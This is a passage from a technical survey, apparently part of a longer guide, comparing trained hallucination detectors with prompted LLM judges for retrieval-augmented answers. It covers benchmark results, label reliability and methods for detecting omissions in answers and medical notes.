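HHEM-1.0 could read only 512 tokens, with the source and answer combined. The open version 2.1 has no fixed limit, but its base model trained mostly on short inputs. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares this version with the company's paid one, HHEM-2.3, at a pass mark of 0.5. On RAGTruth summaries, the open model gave unsupported answers a median score of at least 0.643 in every length group, so it passed more than half of them. On one set of dialogue summaries, its recall fell from 53% with shorter contexts to 33% with longer ones.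 On another set it rose from 35% to 67%, so length isn't the only factor. The paid version did better throughout, though Vectara ran the comparison to promote it. The test still shows that a detector may accept a long context without checking it well.

### Lynx: reasons before a verdict

Lynx is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3. Ravi and colleagues took 600 examples from each of four datasets, including RAGTruth. In half of the examples, they had GPT-4o change the correct answer so that it still looked valid but contradicted the document. GPT-4o then wrote reasons for the correct verdict, and they trained Lynx on these reasons followed by the verdict, PASS or FAIL.

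This is ordinary language-model training, in which the loss depends on the probability of each next token in the example reply. Most of those tokens belong to the reasons, and only the last few give the verdict. The prompt also included the change GPT-4o had made, so the examples show how to explain an error whose location is known, while Lynx has to find errors without that help.

The larger Lynx averaged 87.4% accuracy on HaluBench, the test set that Ravi and colleagues built, compared with 80.1% for Llama 3 before the extra training. In four of HaluBench's six parts, the errors were planted in the same way as in the training data. In the RAGTruth part, language models made the errors without being asked to, and the extra training lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 80.2%. Only 160 of that part's 900 answers contain an unsupported statement, so passing every answer would have scored 82.2%. Training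 Llama 3 on the original examples plus 2,000 more from RAGTruth raised its accuracy on that part to 85.8%, but the resulting model did slightly worse than Lynx on four of the other five parts.

Lynx can also flag refusals and incomplete answers along with unsupported ones, which is why its precision was between 36% and 57% in *MAM-AI*, the study of a medical system in Zanzibar. One possible cause is that nearly all the answers in its training data are either correct or contain an error, so it had few refusals to learn from. The *MAM-AI* researchers had GPT-5 sort the answers that Lynx flagged, and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions.

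Patronus AI trained Lynx on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, according to the hosting service Featherless on its page *PatronusAI/Llama-3-Patronus-Lynx-70B-Instruct*. The company later released a second 8-billion-parameter version trained on long contexts. It has since retired Lynx as a product, according to its *Research paper* page.

### LettuceDetect: a label for every token

LettuceDetect uses ModernBERT, an encoder, which turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the text on both sides, rather than generating text. The model takes the context, question and answer as input in one sequence, and an added layer converts the list for each answer token into a probability that the token is unsupported. In training, an answer token is labelled 1 if RAGTruth's annotators marked it as part of a hallucination and 0 otherwise. Only answer tokens count towards the loss. LettuceDetect doesn't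 distinguish contradictions from baseless additions.

The refund answer might get the scores below, which are invented. Each word or punctuation mark counts as one token here, though real tokenizers split some words.

| Answer tokens | Correct labels | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| You, can, get, a, refund, within | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.12 |
| 60, days | 1, 1 | 0.91, 0.64 |
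| (comma) | 0 | 0.38 |
| paid, within, five, working, days | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83, 0.88, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 |
| (full stop) | 0 | 0.22 |

If this were a training example, "60" would add 0.09 to the loss, because the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.91. If that probability were 0.10, "60" would add 2.30.

When checking a new answer, LettuceDetect joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into spans. Here the spans are "60 days" and "paid within five working days". Small changes in the scores can move the boundaries. If the comma had scored 0.55, the two spans would have merged into one. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would also shrink the first span to "60".

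The simplest way to judge the whole answer is to fail it if it has any flagged span, which means comparing the highest token score, 0.95, with 0.5. Averaging the token scores would be a poor choice because the mean of these 15 scores is 0.45, so the answer would pass even though the detector had found both errors. In a longer answer, a wrong number would affect the average even less.

Unsupported tokens are also rare. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* used question-answering and summary examples for training in which annotators had marked only 5.9% of the characters as unsupported, so accuracy is nearly useless as a guide during training. Kovács and Recski kept the version of their model with the best token-level F1.

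On RAGTruth's test answers, the larger LettuceDetect found 54% of the unsupported characters with 65% precision. It was better at identifying which answers contained unsupported text, with 78% recall and 80% precision, because it only has to find part of one unsupported passage to flag an answer. The detector accepts up to 4,096 tokens but was not trained on inputs that long, since the longest example in RAGTruth is 2,632 tokens.

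### Where the labels come from

Answers that models wrote in normal use, labeled by humans, are the most realistic training data, but they are expensive to label and become outdated. RAGTruth's annotators earned $25 an hour, and two of them read every response. The responses came from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. A detector trained on them learns to find the errors those models made, and a current model may make different ones.

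A detector also learns the annotators' rules. Niu and colleagues had annotators mark details that may be true but aren't in the context, such as a restaurant taking credit cards. This rule suits a strict RAG system. These cases have separate tags, so developers who want a looser rule can remove them.

A detector can also learn from the mix of tasks in its training data to flag a format instead of checking the text. In RAGTruth, 68.6% of the business overviews written from structured data contain a hallucination, compared with 29.1% of the answers to questions. A detector that flagged every overview would get an F1 of about 81% on that task without checking any of them.

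Planting errors in answers costs much less than having people label them, and the exact location of each error is already known. It also allows training in languages with no human-labelled data. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extended LettuceDetect to Danish and Icelandic by having a language model write faulty answers.

But a planted error may not resemble a natural one. For Lynx, GPT-4o changed correct answers as little as possible, whereas a generator can add a whole invented sentence or misread a table. A detector may then learn to recognise patterns in the altering model's edits, which would be consistent with Lynx's drop on RAGTruth. Planting can also fail to produce an error, as it did with AlignScore's "wrong" answers. Human experts checked 200 HaluBench examples and agreed with 94% of the labels.

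A larger model can also label existing answers, as GPT-4 did for Luna, an earlier encoder. The detector then learns to copy the larger model, including its mistakes. If the larger model regularly overlooks a change from "may" to "will", the detector learns to treat such changes as supported. MiniCheck reduces this risk by giving GPT-4 easier questions, usually about one fact and a few sentences, on which it makes fewer mistakes than on a full document.

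Labels may also be too coarse for the task. In HalluRAG, another set of RAG answers, GPT-4o labelled whole sentences. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) needed token labels, so they marked every token in a faulty sentence as unsupported. Under that rule, a correct statement such as "You can get a refund" would count as a hallucination if the same sentence gave the wrong deadline.

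### Newer small checkers

Several newer checkers are small language models that can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, can do this before answering yes or no. *HalluGuard* (2025) presents another small reasoning model for RAG. The 2024 designs are still common baselines. For example, *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Lynx, HHEM and two sizes of MiniCheck, including a later one with 7 billion parameters.

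Training a detector on reasons written by a larger model, as with Lynx, teaches it to imitate those reasons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on pairs of outputs for the same input, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. RAG-HAT used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to find and describe hallucinations. It reached an F1 of 83.9% on RAGTruth answers, compared with 79.2% for the much smaller LettuceDetect. HaluCheck, from 2025, combines DPO with a curriculum, a planned order of training examples.

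Reinforcement learning can train a checker without example replies to copy. The checker writes its reasoning and a verdict, software compares the verdict with the label, and training makes attempts with correct verdicts more likely. But a correct verdict can follow from bad reasoning. A checker that rejected the refund answer because "the shop doesn't offer refunds" would receive the full reward. FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter detector from 2025, therefore uses rewards for both the verdict and the quality of the explanation.

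Larger models aren't always better at marking the exact words that are unsupported. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained to list unsupported spans. Its F1 on answers to questions was 39.8%, against 64.4% for the smaller LettuceDetect, but on summaries Llama's F1 was three points higher.

Their own detector is an encoder about the size of LettuceDetect. It hides each word of the answer in turn and looks for the part of the context that best matches the gap. A weak match means the word is probably unsupported, and a strong match shows the reader where to look for evidence. On answers to questions, the detector found 83% of the unsupported characters, compared with 62% for LettuceDetect, but its precision was lower, at 41% compared with 67%.

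### Detectors that use a model's internal activity

Some detectors use signals from inside a language model as it processes the answer. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) measures how much the probabilities for the next token change when random documents replace the retrieved ones. If "60" in an answer is as likely after a random page as after the refund policy, the policy probably had little influence on it. LUMINA also measures how late in the model's layers the prediction settles, as a sign that it depends on stored knowledge. A token's suspicion score is a weighted difference between the two measures, and the answer's score is the average over its tokens. LUMINA's AUROC was above 0.9 on HalluRAG, up to 13% better than earlier methods of this type. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so this result partly measures agreement with GPT-4o. The method needs access to the model's layers and token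 probabilities. In the main tests, the same open model wrote and checked the answers.

CORTEX works without access to the generator's internals. It runs the finished answer through a separate open model, once with the documents and once without, and a small trained classifier uses the change in each token's internal representation to decide whether the token is supported. On RAGTruth's questions and on HalluRAG, it ranked tokens better than five other methods, including RAGLens, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features and selects those associated with hallucinations. CORTEX also adjusts the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to share a label, which suits long unsupported passages but can hide a short error. At the setting for whole answers, Furumai and colleagues' formula divides the odds that a single suspicious token is unsupported by about 176 if the tokens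 around it are clearly supported. A lone wrong number, such as "60" in an otherwise correct refund answer, would need a raw score above 0.99 for its adjusted score to stay above 0.5.

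## How accurate are the checks, and which kind is better?

In published tests, the best checkers have a balanced accuracy of about 75%, where guessing would give 50%, and they do much worse on hard cases. Large prompted judges usually score a few points higher than trained detectors, and trained detectors beat prompted models of the same size. This ranking depends on how long the context is and what kind of errors the test contains, and it reversed on one popular test set after annotators relabelled the answers.

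### RAGTruth and the early lead of trained detectors

Before 2024, most collections of hallucinations contained errors that researchers had planted. Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth from errors that models made on their own. They had six models respond to each of 2,965 inputs across three tasks, which were answering everyday questions from three web passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data, and summarising news. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 43.1% of the 17,790 responses. Furumai and colleagues still describe RAGTruth as the only public RAG test set with human labels detailed enough to evaluate detectors token by token.

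The first comparison on RAGTruth used the responses to 450 inputs that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 37.1% | 92.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo missed very few faulty responses, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. The trained Llama was also better at marking the exact words at fault, with an F1 of 52.7% against GPT-4 Turbo's 28.3%. It had an advantage, though, because the responses it was trained on came from the same six models and tasks as the test responses and were labelled under the same rules.

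A newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got much the same result. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026), it averaged 95.4% recall and 48.2% precision over the three tasks. Its F1 was 61.6%, compared with 72.8% for the larger LettuceDetect and 78.0% for RAG-HAT, both trained detectors. When the researchers had Gemini turn the documents into a database and query it before deciding, its F1 rose to 71.3%, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms.

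But some of those false alarms may have been real errors that the annotators missed. A second round of annotation on 408 of the test answers, released as RAGTruth++, raised the number of spans labeled as hallucinated from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues scored several checkers against the new labels. They also ran RT4CHART, their claim-by-claim procedure, with a second judge model, GLM-4.7.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
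|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (trained) | 92.1% | 23.3% | 37.1% |
| HHEM (trained) | 100% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, one direct prompt | 86.1% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 80.8% | 98.3% | 88.7% |

The trained detectors' flags were nearly always right, but the detectors missed about three-quarters of the faulty answers. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, so it may have learned to miss the same errors as the original annotators.

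The gap was smaller on RAGTruth-Enhance, the larger relabelled set, where LettuceDetect's recall was 54.5%. GLM-4.7 is a stronger model than GPT-4o mini and was the best judge on RAGTruth++, but its F1 on this set was lower (79.5% against 84.5%) because a third of its flags were false alarms.

### Four datasets compared

A broader comparison comes from Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Several of them work at Vectara, which makes HHEM. They tested checkers on four sets of summaries, with RAGTruth's original labels for one of them. AggreFact contains summaries by models from before ChatGPT, and the TofuEval part summarises meetings. This selection from their results gives balanced accuracy:

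| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 79.3% | 81.6% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 74.4% |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, trained | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
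| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 72.8% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 53.4% | 65.7% |

GPT-4o's 77.4% is the highest average in the comparison. A checker that missed 23% of faulty summaries and flagged 23% of good ones would score about the same. Scores for prompted models are slightly inflated because they use the best of three prompts, chosen after the results were in.

MiniCheck 7B scores within four points of GPT-4o. Among models small enough to run cheaply, training makes a clear difference. MiniCheck beats a prompted Qwen model of the same size by about eight points, and HHEM also beats the Qwen model despite being far smaller.

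The HHEM row gives its score on summaries split into claims, which was slightly higher than its score on whole summaries. Splitting helped the weaker detectors most. It raised the larger AlignScore model's score from 58.3% to 65.2% but lowered MiniCheck 7B's from 73.5% to 71.2%.

### FaithBench and FaithJudge

Every checker in the table does badly on the test set from *FaithBench* (2024). The best result with an ordinary prompt was 68.8%, from o3-mini. The set contains 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 articles, written by ten models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It deliberately uses articles on which existing checkers often disagreed, so the scores describe hard cases rather than typical answers. Versions of HHEM and GPT-4o were among the checkers used to select the articles, which probably lowers those two checkers' scores further.

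Tamber and colleagues got a much better result with their FaithJudge method. Before the model judges a summary, FaithJudge gives it the other nine summaries of the same article, with human annotators' notes on which words are faulty and which part of the article they conflict with. For the refund question, the judge would be given nine other answers in which people had already marked mistakes such as "60 days".

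| Test set | Ordinary prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, clear cases only | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| FaithBench, all cases | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth business overviews | 75.1% | 85.1% |

These are balanced accuracies with o3-mini as the judge. On the clear cases in FaithBench, it still missed 74 of 396 faulty summaries and flagged 27 of 203 good ones. With more annotated summaries in the prompt, it caught more errors and raised only slightly more false alarms. Models probably get the same details in an article wrong, so a list of earlier mistakes helps the judge know which details to check.

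A live service rarely has such a list, because when a customer asks a new question and the retriever returns a new set of passages, nobody has annotated nine earlier answers to that combination. An online shop could make lists for its 20 most common questions if it updated the annotations whenever the policy changed. Such lists are easy to make for a benchmark, because every new model summarises the same articles.

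Examples about other documents are easier to supply but help less reliably. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) put nine fixed examples in the prompt, which improved 11 of the 12 models they tried. In a different test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 stayed at 69% when it was given three examples it had previously got wrong.

### Ranking models by their hallucination rates

Checkers are also used to rank models by how often they hallucinate. The best-known ranking is Vectara's leaderboard, which has run since 2023 and covers more than 130 models. Each model summarises the same short articles (median length about 217 words), and HHEM estimates the share of summaries that contain a hallucination.

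Tamber and colleagues tested the leaderboard's ranking against human labels for the ten models in FaithBench. Of the 45 pairs of models, the leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human ranking, and FaithJudge put six in the opposite order. The human ranking itself changed depending on which kinds of hallucination were counted.

Estimates of models' hallucination rates are even less certain than their rankings. When three judges checked the same 511 responses by o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash found hallucinations in 29 of them (6%), o3-mini itself in 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18%). All three judges still placed o3-mini first or second of the three models they compared. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers' errors in estimating accuracy are inconsistent across systems, so a correction worked out on one model may be wrong for another.

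### Planted errors, natural errors and long contexts

Some test sets make checkers look almost perfect. HaluEval is a large one, with wrong answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to write. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared it with test sets of naturally occurring errors, including their own, TRIVIA+.

TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers from three models to questions from five existing datasets, which cover subjects from general trivia to COVID-19. The researchers looked for questions where the strongest model's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer, since those answers were more likely to be wrong, and then collected answers from the other two models. Up to six people labelled each sentence. An answer counted as faulty if it had at least one faulty sentence, and 35% of answers did.

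The table gives F1 scores for a Mistral 7B model trained on each dataset and for a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column gives the F1 score of a checker that flags every answer, calculated from the share of faulty answers.

| Test set | Errors | Trained Mistral 7B | Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Planted | 99.6% | 82.5% | 67% |
| RAGTruth questions | Natural | 67.1% | 61.7% | 30% |
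| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 66.3% | 69.4% | 52% |

The trained model's near-perfect score on HaluEval is weak evidence of its ability to check an answer against a context. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the texts, the planted errors formed a separate group, while natural errors were mixed in with supported answers. Claude scored 17 points lower, but it had no training on HaluEval and so couldn't learn to recognise the planted answers by their style.

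On natural errors, the prompted judge was competitive with the trained model, even though the trained model had a slight advantage because the researchers set its pass mark using the test answers. But the trained model, Mistral 7B, is old and had a fairly light form of training, so a newer model with more extensive training might have done better. Most of the checkers caught contradictions and baseless additions about equally often on TRIVIA+, whereas the span detector described earlier missed most contradictions.

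TRIVIA+ also has much longer contexts than the other sets, up to 94,000 characters. F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on contexts of more than 5,000 characters than on those of less than 1,000:

| Checker | Under 1,000 characters | Over 5,000 characters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.712 | 0.621 | 0.091 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.504 | 0.221 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.508 | 0.231 |

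SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers that a model gives to the same question.

Part of the drop in F1 arises because a smaller share of answers was faulty with long contexts (27.8%) than with short ones (40.0%). If each checker's recall and false-alarm rate stayed at their overall values, this difference alone would lower F1 by about 0.09. That accounts for all of the prompted judge's drop but less than half of the trained detector's. Long contexts therefore seem to have made the trained detector less accurate, but there is no clear sign that they affected the judge. The detector may have done worse partly because the researchers left the longest 16% of examples out of its training data.

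Five thousand characters is only about 800 words, so "long" here is still short for a current RAG system. Some methods still had trouble. ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal attention, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers, even on a 95-gigabyte graphics card.

### How reliable the human labels are

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about what counts as support. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 74.9% of the final labels, so it may be about as reliable as one trained annotator. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the annotators labelled sentences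 and Claude judged whole answers.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far a reader may go beyond the text. The TRIVIA+ guidelines accept "the company handles fulfillment logistics" when the source lists picking, packing and shipping. They reject an answer that calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar when the article only calls him "Docter", even though he has that job. Annotators could look up general terms, but not facts about particular people, events or dates.

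FaithBench labels additions "benign" if they are true but not in the source, like Docter's title, and uses "questionable" for cases that the annotators couldn't settle. Together, the two labels account for 151 of the 750 summaries, and agreement between annotators was low on both. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries. Whether those flags were correct depends on how strictly the service's answers must keep to the source.

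Researchers also treat these labels differently from test to test. The 84.0% for FaithJudge leaves out both kinds of doubtful case, and the 77.6% counts them all as unsupported. The original FaithBench tests grouped benign summaries with the good ones and questionable summaries with the faulty ones. These differences can change a checker's score on the same benchmark by several points.

Other labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 test sets and had four language models judge each one. If a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning passed a review by three more prompted judges, two people rechecked the example. They found that 117 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the checker had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club.

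MiniCheck 7B ranked second of nine checkers, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fell to fifth after the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported examples, rose from 73.4% to 81.2%, while the score of OpenAI's o1 rose more, from 72.7% to 85.4%.

Like the relabelling for RAGTruth-Enhance, this correction method favours prompted judges, because people rechecked only the labels that a language model had disputed. Seo and colleagues excluded the four screening models from the ranking, but other language models may make similar mistakes.

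The judge isn't always right when it disagrees with the annotators, either. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ran three judges on 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. Qwen flagged 74.4% of them, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%. The annotators surely missed some errors, but a judge that flags nearly every answer they marked as clean isn't much use as a filter.

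Labels written by a language model are cheaper but can be very misleading. Chen and colleagues scored their checkers a second time, using a prompted model's labels as the correct answers. The F1 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three examples in its prompt rose from 69.2% to 92.9%, because it mostly agreed with the other prompted model, including on its mistakes. The trained Mistral gained less, from 66.3% to 70.8%. Any test that takes its labels from a model can inflate the scores of similar models.

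Wrong labels in the training data did less damage. With about 15% of labels wrong, the trained model's F1 fell by two or three points, and it made little difference whether the mistakes were random or copied from real annotators. F1 hardly changed for models prompted with a few labelled examples.

### Detectors trained on older models' errors

RAGTruth is a common source of training data. Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B produced about 90% of its 7,664 faulty responses, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the other 807.

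*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this imbalance. Its method draws a graph for each answer to a RAGTruth question, linking the answer's sentences to retrieved passages with similar meanings. Hallucinated sentences had fewer links on average for the three Llama 2 models, as one would expect, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, hallucinated answers had slightly stronger links than supported ones. For example, GPT-4's instructions for cleaning under a laptop's keys included an unsupported step, but the wording followed the passages so closely that the answer got the highest possible score.

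If stronger models generally make errors like this, a detector that relies on how much an answer's wording differs from the source's will get worse as generators improve, or even start to rate faulty answers above sound ones. But the evidence for such a reversal is weak. The differences were between 0.007 and 0.038 on a scale from −0.33 to 1, and all six models fitted the pattern at only one of five settings for how similar two texts must be to be linked. GPT-4 also hallucinated in only 4.4% of its answers, which implies about six faulty ones in the test set.

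Other signals seem to transfer better between generators. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) trained a classifier on the internal activity of an open model as it processes an answer. The classifier's AUROC was 0.85 on GPT-4's answers and 0.81 on Mistral 7B's, with no reversal. However, all of these generators were in RAGTruth, so the classifier wasn't tested on models released since.

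Researchers can also update training data with automatic labels. *LEMON* (2026) added answers from three newer open models to RAGTruth and used a larger Qwen model to mark the hallucinated words. Most of the marks in the inspected sample were correct, and the most common error was marking text that wasn't hallucinated.

### Results with newer judges

Most of these figures come from old judges. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Larger models generally did better in the comparison of four datasets, so the best current judges probably score above 77%. The improvement is hard to estimate because wrong and ambiguous labels limit what even a perfect checker could score.

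The prompt still needs testing, even with newer models. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.306 with one prompt and 0.779 with another in the same setting. Claude Opus 4.7 varied much less, scoring between 0.67 and 0.71 with three prompts.

### Choosing between them

A large prompted judge is the better choice when contexts are long or when support for a claim is spread over several passages. MiniCheck 7B fell furthest behind the best prompted model on examples that needed several steps of reasoning, although Seo and colleagues narrowed the gap by training on synthetic examples of that kind. A judge also suits a service that has no labelled answers of its own or often changes its generator, because writing a new prompt takes an afternoon, while preparing new training data takes weeks.

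A trained detector makes more sense for large numbers of short answers, or where the hardware can only run a small model. It is also the better choice if the service has plenty of labelled answers from its own generator, because detectors do best on data like their training data. It may also suit a service that would rather let some errors through than reject good answers. On RAGTruth++, over 90% of the trained detectors' flags were right, but they missed most of the faulty answers.

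Published differences of three or four points are a poor basis for choosing between the two kinds of checker, because the choice of prompt or labelling rule can have a larger effect. A better guide is to test both kinds on a few hundred of the service's own answers, labelled by people who know which additions the service can accept. The number of faulty answers in that sample matters more than its total size. If a checker catches 32 of 40 faulty answers, its true recall could plausibly be from 65% to 90%, a range too wide to separate most of the checkers compared here.

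## How can a check notice what an answer leaves out?

To find an omission, a checker has to work in the opposite direction from a support check. It determines from the question and context what the customer needed to know, then looks for that in the answer.

Suppose the generator corrects its refund answer to "You can get a refund within 30 days with a receipt." This passes a support check, but a customer who bought a jacket on sale will wrongly conclude that they can return it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of scholarly question answering, found that subtle omissions could be as harmful as major ones because the answer still seems informative enough. Removing errors can also create omissions. If the system deletes "within 60 days" without replacing it, the answer no longer gives the customer a deadline.

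### Omissions in medical notes

Some of the best evidence on how often models leave things out comes from medicine. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations, trying 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each. Two doctors reviewed every sentence of each note and transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

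| | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) |
| Average per note | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Rated major | 286 (16.7%) | 84 (44%) |

The two percentages have different denominators, so the averages per note are easier to compare. By that measure, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations. A major error was one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Omissions were less likely than hallucinations to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

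One revision of the prompt reduced major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10. It added instructions to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to record whether the patient had drug allergies. These results come from GPT-4, an old model, so current rates may be quite different.

### Scoring the coverage of key points

The usual way to check for omissions has four steps:

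1. A model lists the separate points in the context that bear on the question.
2. Each point gets a weight for its importance to that question.
3. A checker decides whether the answer covers each point.
4. Software divides the weight of the covered points by the total weight.

As a formula:

coverage = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here *w* is a point's weight, and *c* is 1 if the answer covers the point and 0 if it doesn't. For the question "How do refunds work?", with invented weights, the corrected answer would score as follows:

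| Key point in the context | Weight | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop gives refunds | 1 | Yes |
| The limit is 30 days | 3 | Yes |
| The customer needs a receipt | 3 | Yes |
| Sale items are excluded | 3 | No |

Coverage is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70. The original answer, with its 60-day limit and promise of quick payment, covers only the first point and scores 0.10, because a wrong deadline doesn't count as covering the right one.

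The weights depend on the question. If the customer asks "Can I return a jacket I bought in the sale?", the exclusion might have a weight of 3 and the other points 0, so the same corrected answer would score 0.

A coverage score has the same weakness as the share of supported claims. With a pass mark of 0.70, the corrected answer would pass even though it omits the exclusion. It is safer to mark some points as essential and fail any answer that leaves one out.

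### Asking whether anything is missing

A simpler method is to prompt a language model with the context and the answer, and ask whether anything is missing. Models have been surprisingly bad at noticing omissions, even when they don't have to judge what is important. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which ones were gone. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%.

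Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines that the researchers had inserted. All three scored at least 86% on code changes and about 99.5% on poems. Their scores were 57% lower on average when they had to find missing lines.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is responsible, because a model attends to tokens in its input and a missing line has none. When they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. A checker can't add these markers without already knowing where the omissions are. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

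*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested omission checks and support checks side by side on medical notes. The researchers built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs, the faulty note lacked a fact from the consultation. In another 202, it had an added or altered fact. Judges read the transcript and scored each note, and the researchers measured the share of pairs in which the faulty note scored lower, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

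Eight versions of a language model prompted to judge answers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at detecting added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 at detecting omissions. Telling the model to look for omissions helped a little, as did averaging the results of eight calls.

Omissions are harder to detect in live use, because the checker sees only one answer and has no complete version to compare it with. When Fox and colleagues had judges give a yes-or-no verdict on single notes, those told to look for omissions flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete notes.

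People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

### Listing the facts first

A list of key points replaces the open question of what is missing with specific ones, such as "Does the answer mention that sale items are excluded?" Fox and colleagues tried several versions of this. Their pipeline first extracts facts from the transcript without seeing the note, so the note can't influence the list. It then removes weak facts, grades the rest by severity, and checks whether each one is in the note. It flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

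They also tested a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, that tells the judge to list the facts and then check them. The judge had plenty of room to reason. The table compares these methods with ordinary judges. The two middle columns give the scores on pairs, and the last two give the share of single notes flagged.

| Method | Pairs with an omission | Pairs with an added or altered fact | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
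|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no support judge | 0.500 | 0.875 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Best of the eight judges | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple list of about 62 facts | 0.817 | 0.665 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline with severity grades | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists, then checks | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

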